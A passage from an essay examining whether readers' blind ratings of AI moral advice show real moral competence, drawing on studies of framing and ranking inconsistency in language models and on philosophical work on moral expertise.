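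A second study, with 490 participants, found this again. It also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" recommended the opposite action. Cheung and colleagues did not find this bias toward "no" in people or in GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

An invented dilemma shows how the two biases differ. A woman pays her adult brother's rent by automatic monthly transfer, and he has stopped looking for work. If she does nothing, the payments continue.

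| Her question | What omission bias favours | What a bias towards "no" favours |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I cancel the payment?" | Paying | Paying |
| "Should I let the payment continue?" | Paying | Cancelling |

A model with a strong bias towards "no" might answer the question about cancelling like this: "No. Your brother depends on this money for his home, and losing it could make it harder for him to find work. Standing by each other through a difficult year is part of what families are for." It might answer the question about continuing like this: "No. Paying his rent indefinitely may make it easier for him to stop trying. Caring about someone sometimes means trusting him to manage his own life."

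Both explanations are fluent, sympathetic and relevant. A reader who saw either one could reasonably rate it highly, and an expert might find several good considerations in it. But if each reader sees the answer to only one wording, blind ratings can't reveal that the verdict depended on whether she wrote "cancel" or "continue".

The woman's reasons for paying and for cancelling may be evenly balanced, making either choice reasonable, but a good adviser would then tell her that the decision is close. Instead, the two answers present opposite choices as what a caring sister would do. Maier told PsyPost, in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that models are good at giving answers that "superficially appear compelling", and warned people not to rely on them uncritically.

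People share the omission bias, and their moral judgements can depend on the order in which they read the options, so a model's inconsistency doesn't show that people reason better overall. However, a systematic bias towards "no" in a model, or a consistent utilitarian lean, could push many users in the same direction.

### Verdicts that go round in a circle

Verdicts can also conflict with each other even when the wording doesn't change. Suppose a model judges breaking a promise worse than insulting a friend, insulting a friend worse than skipping a funeral, and skipping a funeral worse than breaking a promise. It could defend each judgement well, but no ranking of the three acts fits all three judgements. Verdicts that fit a ranking are called transitive.

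In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity. They took seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they asked which violation was worse, at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders. This gave 12 sets of verdicts per model and 60 in total. They recorded the probability that the model would answer "1" or "2" rather than collecting written answers.

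In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted all the model's judgements about which option in each pair was more likely to be worse. If these judgements were random, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking (7! / 2^21 = 0.24 per cent). But the models were seldom decisive. Only eight sets fitted a ranking when every judgement had to have a probability of at least 90 per cent.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might draw on several moral outlooks, each with its own ranking, and so give different answers at different times. For example, if a model always judges *A* worse than *B* and *B* worse than *C*, every ranking it uses must rate *A* worse than *C*, so a mixture of rankings couldn't lead it to judge *A* worse than *C* only half the time. Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with such a mixture.

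GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did best. It fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and decisively in 6. The other models, all from 2025, were Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the verdicts failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set of Grok's verdicts, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least serious. If the researchers listed the principles in a fixed order when making the pairs, a model that always chose the first option would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, which would reverse when the options changed places. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary for weighing moral values, but not as proof that a model is weighing them.

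When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. They call this ranking an artefact because it matched none of the individual sets. That may be too dismissive, since averaging over both orders cancels a preference for the first option and so could reveal a weak but real tendency to treat physical harm as worse. Still, someone who asks for advice gets one answer to one wording, and averaging over 12 sets doesn't make that answer more reliable.

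The test also gave the models no chance to reason before answering, because the researchers needed the probability of the first thing each model would write. They had to exclude Claude, which does not provide these probabilities. Models that reason first can reach different conclusions, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the models they tested would become more consistent if they did.

### The facsimile problem

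*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and several co-authors, considers what would count as better evidence. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. All the blind ratings measure moral performance at most.

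They call their central difficulty the facsimile problem. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises it, a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Two systems could write the same paragraph about why a landlord should not have read his tenant's diary, and a reader could not tell from the paragraph that one had reasoned from the facts of the case while the other had reproduced what people usually write about diaries.

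Changing a familiar case might show whether a system is only imitating moral discussions. Suppose a trolley is heading towards five crash-test dummies, and diverting it would kill a worker on the other track. A system that imitates discussions of the usual trolley case might recommend diverting it to save five, while a system that responds to the relevant facts would leave it alone. Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. Adversarial tests, such as the dummy case, are designed to expose imitation. Confirmatory tests check for positive signs of competence, such as a verdict that changes when real people replace the dummies.

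Deciding what a competent model should do in such tests is often difficult. Haas and colleagues point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations, moral and non-moral, whose relevance varies with the context. Whether a person is 17 or 18 doesn't affect whether you may steal from her, but it may matter a great deal to whether you may show her a film. Researchers who write a test therefore need moral judgement of their own to know which changes should affect the verdict.

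Haas and colleagues also note that companies offer the same models to people with different moral traditions. A model might reasonably give families in two countries different advice about caring for an elderly parent, so not every inconsistency is a failure. But no moral tradition holds that the answer should depend on whether the options are called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Relabelling the options is therefore a particularly fair test, but a narrow one, because a model that always recommended the same bad action would pass.

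No single test can rule out imitation, since a similar case may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have learned the trick that the test uses. Passing a large and varied set of new cases would make imitation a less plausible explanation. To keep passing, a system that only imitated would need something that worked much like an ability to respond to the relevant facts. Philosophers could still ask whether it understood those facts, but people who rely on its advice would have much less reason to worry.

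Joshua May, a co-author and philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university that he and his co-authors wanted to "pump the brakes" on claims about these models. The article argues that showing moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A hospital can't test a model on every organ transplant decision it will face. A model that only imitates moral reasoning could do well on those tests, then misjudge an unfamiliar case in an equally fluent and reassuring paragraph.

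## Whether a reader can recognise moral competence in an explanation

Blind ratings are evidence of moral competence only if readers can recognise it. Philosophers since Plato have similarly asked how somebody who needs moral advice can tell which human advisers are good at giving it.

### The credentials problem

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi named the credentials problem, which is that people who need a moral adviser don't know enough to tell whether the advice is correct, so they can't tell whether the adviser is an expert. Moral experts could judge the adviser, but they don't need the advice.

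Suppose a woman is selling a house whose cellar floods every spring. It is August, the cellar is dry, and the buyer hasn't asked. She doesn't know whether she has to tell him, so she asks two friends, who disagree. She can't pick the better adviser by checking whose answer is right, because she doesn't know the right answer herself.

People can often recognise an answer they couldn't find, so the problem is less serious than this suggests. Someone stuck on a crossword clue may see at once that her husband's suggestion is right. Similarly, one friend might point out to the seller that the buyer can't discover the flooding by looking, because he is viewing the house in summer. The seller hadn't thought of that, but she can see that it is true and that it matters.

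Most people also start with some moral knowledge. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, observes that almost everyone knows of the moral presumptions against deceiving or injuring people. A reader who knows that much can reject advice to paint over the damp. That knowledge may not be enough if the seller needs the full price to pay for her mother's care, because the reader then has to weigh one serious consideration against another. It also helps less with omissions, because a reader who can recognise a good reason when she sees it won't notice that one is missing unless she has thought of it herself.

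### Moral verdicts and independent checks

In other fields, people can check an expert's results without understanding the subject. They can see whether it rains when a forecaster says it will. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that controversial moral questions lack such an independent check. If the seller tells the buyer about the cellar, his reaction won't show whether she was obliged to tell him.

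McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, treats doubts about moral experts as a problem for moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, so it is puzzling that deferring to those people seems so odd. Realists may be able to reply, in part, that moral experts could exist even though nobody else has a way to check who they are.

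Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, apply McGrath's point to AI. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle it. If they disagree about treatment, they may be able to appeal to their profession's accepted standard of care. Moral advisers often have neither option. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from one ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed a definite verdict on every case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. The program could approximate the advice its ethicist would give, but this didn't show that she was the right person to copy.

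McGrath has also argued that when people disagree about such questions, each may have no better reason to think the other mistaken than to think herself mistaken. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, replies that objections of this kind assume too narrow a picture of moral knowledge, in which an expert simply knows the one true answer. But McGrath's point is still useful for interpreting low ratings, because a reader who marks a text down for reaching a different verdict from hers may be the one who is wrong.

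Some moral answers are easier to check than others, however. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* describes several points on which hospital ethicists agree, including that patients capable of deciding for themselves may refuse any treatment. It adds that many uncertain cases depend on clinical facts, such as whether someone is in pain. If a chatbot told a hospital to override a capable patient's refusal, an ethicist could mark the answer wrong without settling which moral theory is true.

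The results of advice can also be some evidence of whether it was morally good. If people who follow one neighbour's advice about family quarrels keep ending up on better terms with their relatives, and nothing else in their lives has changed, her advice was probably good. The inference is imperfect because doing the right thing can leave people worse off, and the seller may lose thousands of pounds by mentioning the cellar. Readers in the blind ratings didn't have this evidence, because they only read two texts about a case and never learned what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

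### Judging experts by their arguments

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the two experts' competence (including formal qualifications), signs of bias, and track records. A reader who rates two texts blind has only the arguments to judge by.

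Researchers have a good reason to hide the source of an explanation, since readers who know it may judge the label instead of the text. But Goldman suggests that the best evidence of expertise may be a track record. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130. Most people can't judge it now, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check it. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a novice can conclude that the astronomer knows something the novice doesn't.

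Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener's belief. In direct justification, the listener accepts the conclusion because she can see that the premises are true and support it, as the seller does when she accepts the point about viewing the house in August. In indirect justification, she can't assess the argument itself, but she infers from how well someone argues that he probably knows more. Suppose the seller's friends debate whether the flooding is a structural defect. She can't follow the details, but one friend answers every point the other raises, while the other can't answer his. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and considers it a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise.

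Goldman is more cautious about quick and smooth replies. They may show that an expert has already thought about the objections, but "stylistic polish" can also make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses seem better informed than they are. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the sophists' day. There is arguably such a market for language models too, since companies train them partly on which answers people prefer.

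A reader can get direct justification more easily from a moral explanation than from most expert testimony. A cancer specialist's argument depends largely on premises that her patients can't check, whereas anyone can check most of the reasons in a moral explanation. A reader of the robbery case can see that a gun frightens the victim even if it never goes off. Weighing the reasons is harder. The seller can easily confirm that the buyer can't see the flooding and that her mother needs care, but she may still want help deciding which matters more.

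Indirect justification is harder to get from the blind ratings than from a debate. Goldman's novice watches two experts answer each other, but the readers who compared GPT-4 with students, or GPT-4o with Appiah, saw finished texts whose authors never had to answer an objection. Neither author could show dialectical superiority, so readers had little except polish from which to infer competence. Even a live debate wouldn't completely solve the problem, because a listener must understand a reply fairly well to know whether it rebuts the objection, and "That's a completely different situation" can sound like a good reply to almost any objection.

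### Moral skill and the ability to explain

Even if readers could reliably identify the better explanation, its author might not be more morally competent. That depends on how much of moral competence consists in giving reasons, which philosophers disagree about.

Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares virtue to a practical skill. She thinks skilled people understand why they do things as they do and can explain it to a learner, rather than just having a knack or a habit copied from a teacher. For example, an apprentice electrician who only remembers where the wires went in the last house won't know where to put them in the next one.

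On Annas's account, an inability to explain counts against a claim to moral skill, so a competent author should be able to earn a decent rating. But an incompetent author might earn one too, just as someone who has never wired a plug could memorise an electrician's explanations. The skill Annas describes comes from practice and shows in action.

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. Richter notes that understanding in Hills's sense requires grasping how the reasons bear on the verdict. People with this understanding can follow someone else's explanation, give their own, and work out the verdict from the reasons, including in a new case that resembles the old one.

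If the seller understands why she should mention the flooding, she will see that the same reason applies to the neighbour who plays the drums at night, whom the buyer hasn't heard, but not to the ugly wallpaper, which he can see for himself. A high rating for her paragraph about the cellar would be some evidence that she can explain that case. To find out whether she understands it in Hills's sense, someone would have to ask her about the drums and the wallpaper.

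Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought that people use rules and explicit reasoning mainly in the earlier stages of learning a skill. A learner driver changes gear at the speed his instructor told him to, while an experienced driver does it without thinking. *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes an international chess master who held his own against a slightly weaker master in very fast games while adding up numbers read aloud to him. The Dreyfuses later extended this account to ethics, arguing that a moral expert responds to the situation directly and may have no principle to cite. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, likewise draw on tacit knowledge, which people can use without being able to put it fully into words.

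If the Dreyfus brothers are right, a high rating for an explanation is weak evidence of moral competence. Someone who still relies on rules might explain a judgement well, while the wisest person in the study might write "You just have to tell him" and be rated lower every time. But a chess master doesn't need to explain his moves because they win games, and moral judgement has no comparable score. Without reasons or a long record of good judgement, other people can't easily distinguish a moral expert's intuition from a prejudice, so it is fair to ask her for an explanation.

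Driver (2014), in *Moral Expertise*, traces some of these disagreements to a failure to separate kinds of expertise. Someone may be an expert in moral judgement, practice or analysis, and expertise in practice doesn't imply expertise in the other two. Cholbi explains her point by comparing morality with language. A fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet may all be experts in Italian, though none can necessarily do what the others do.

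On Driver's account, a high rating for an explanation would mainly be evidence of skill in analysis. It might also be evidence of the author's judgement if the right verdict was hard to find, but not of skill in practice. Cholbi argued in 2007 that genuine moral experts must also be motivated by their own moral judgements, which a reader can't check from a paragraph.

Driver adds that expertise is relative to a comparison group, so GPT-4 could be an expert in moral analysis compared with beginners in philosophy without being one compared with professional philosophers. Meincke and colleagues' pilot tested GPT-4, not the later GPT-4o. Only 11 experts chose between the model's advice and Appiah's, too few to show how it compares with even one philosopher.

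Her distinctions help reconcile the other accounts. Annas and Hills are persuasive about analysis, where someone who can't explain a verdict is missing most of the skill. The Dreyfus brothers are more persuasive about practice, since someone like the nurse who stays with a frightened patient may act well without being able to say why. The ratings are therefore least informative about practice, which matters most when a system acts for people as well as advising them.

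### Persuasion without regard for truth

A further doubt concerns how a model produces its explanations. In *On Bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true as long as it serves their purpose. What a bullshitter says may still happen to be true.

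Aharoni and colleagues worried that language models might talk about morality in this way. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

The charge has some force in ethics. A popular moral mistake is likely to be common in the text a model learns from and to please the people whose preferences guide its later training. Developers can also reward a model for correct answers in mathematics, but this is much harder for controversial moral questions because there is no independent way to check the answers.

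One reply is that an explanation can be good whatever produced it. If a parrot said by chance that nobody can see a spring flood in August, the seller would have just as good a reason to mention the cellar. Goldman distinguishes between a reader who can check the premises and see that they support the conclusion, and one who infers that the conclusion is probably right because the author seems competent. The first doesn't have to rely on the author, but for the second it matters a great deal whether the author is sensitive to the truth. So the charge doesn't show that a model's explanation is bad, but it does give readers less reason to infer from a good explanation that its author is trustworthy.

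Even readers who check every sentence usually trust the author not to have left out something important. Suppose the seller's letter also mentions that she told the buyer in June that the house was dry. An adviser could truthfully reply that buyers should arrange a survey and that no seller lists every fault. Both statements would pass a check, but the advice would ignore that she had already misled the buyer.

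A good adviser may also not need to care about the truth. We trust a thermometer because its reading changes with the temperature. A model's verdicts might similarly change with the morally relevant facts, even if the model cares about nothing. Researchers can test this by changing the facts of a case, but readers can't judge it from a single explanation.

### How much a win should change our minds

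Readers' preference for a text may reveal little about whether its author reasons well about morality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers prefer a text to a student's 70 per cent of the time when its author reasons well about morality and writes well, and 65 per cent of the time when its author only writes well.

Suppose you think a text is equally likely to be by a skilled author or a merely fluent one, and a reader then prefers it to the student's. If readers would prefer 70 of 100 texts by skilled authors and 65 of 100 by merely fluent ones, the chance that a skilled author wrote this one rises only from 50 per cent to 70 / (70 + 65), or about 52 per cent.

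How far a win raises the estimate depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on how high they are. If skilled authors won 95 per cent of the time and merely fluent ones 90 per cent, a win would look more impressive but would raise the estimate only to about 51 per cent.

Adding readers doesn't necessarily help. Goldman uses the same kind of calculation to show that a second opinion adds nothing if it is equally likely to agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong. Suppose two readers share a taste for calm, orderly prose. When the first prefers the unknown author's text, the second agrees 90 per cent of the time, whether the author is skilled or merely fluent. Both would then prefer a skilled author's text 63 per cent of the time (0.70 × 0.90) and a merely fluent author's 58.5 per cent of the time (0.65 × 0.90). An author whose text both readers prefer still has a 52 per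 cent chance of being skilled.

Independent wins on different cases would add more evidence, but slowly. An author would need 28 in a row to raise the estimate to 89 per cent. We would also need to know quite precisely how often skilled and merely fluent authors win. If both won 70 per cent of the time, even 28 wins in a row would be no evidence of skill.

In a better test, authors who are merely fluent would usually fail. The table compares some possibilities, again with invented numbers and an initial estimate of 50 per cent.

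| Test | Skilled author wins | Merely fluent author wins | Chance that a winner is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 70% | 65% | 52% |
| All texts in the same plain style | 65% | 50% | 57% |
| Important fact buried in the case | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Buried fact, and readers can ask questions | 85% | 20% | 81% |

With a buried fact, three independent wins would raise the estimate to 89 per cent, the same as 28 wins with the original texts.

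Hiding a fact in the letter helps only if readers know it when they choose between the answers. Otherwise they may miss it too and prefer the kinder answer. Researchers could let the advisers answer the letter about Mrs Hale, then tell readers that Martin is a fraudster before they compare the answers. This resembles Goldman's eclipse, because readers can now check something that was harder to see before. The letter would need to contain enough clues to the fraud, because it would be unfair to mark down an adviser for missing something nobody could have known.

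If readers could ask questions, they could follow up the advice about the cellar by asking about the drums and the wallpaper. A fluent author might answer these smoothly too, so readers would need to check whether the new verdicts fit the reasons the author had already given.

Researchers could also measure how well readers recognise good reasoning. The credentials problem makes it difficult to find authors whose moral skill is already known, so researchers could instead take explanations that nearly everyone accepts as sound and replace the main reason in each with an irrelevant one, keeping the style and length the same. If readers chose the sound version nine times out of ten, their preferences between other texts would be some evidence of which is better reasoned, at least in cases of similar difficulty. If they chose it only about half the time, a model's win over a student or a columnist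 would be almost no evidence of its moral competence.
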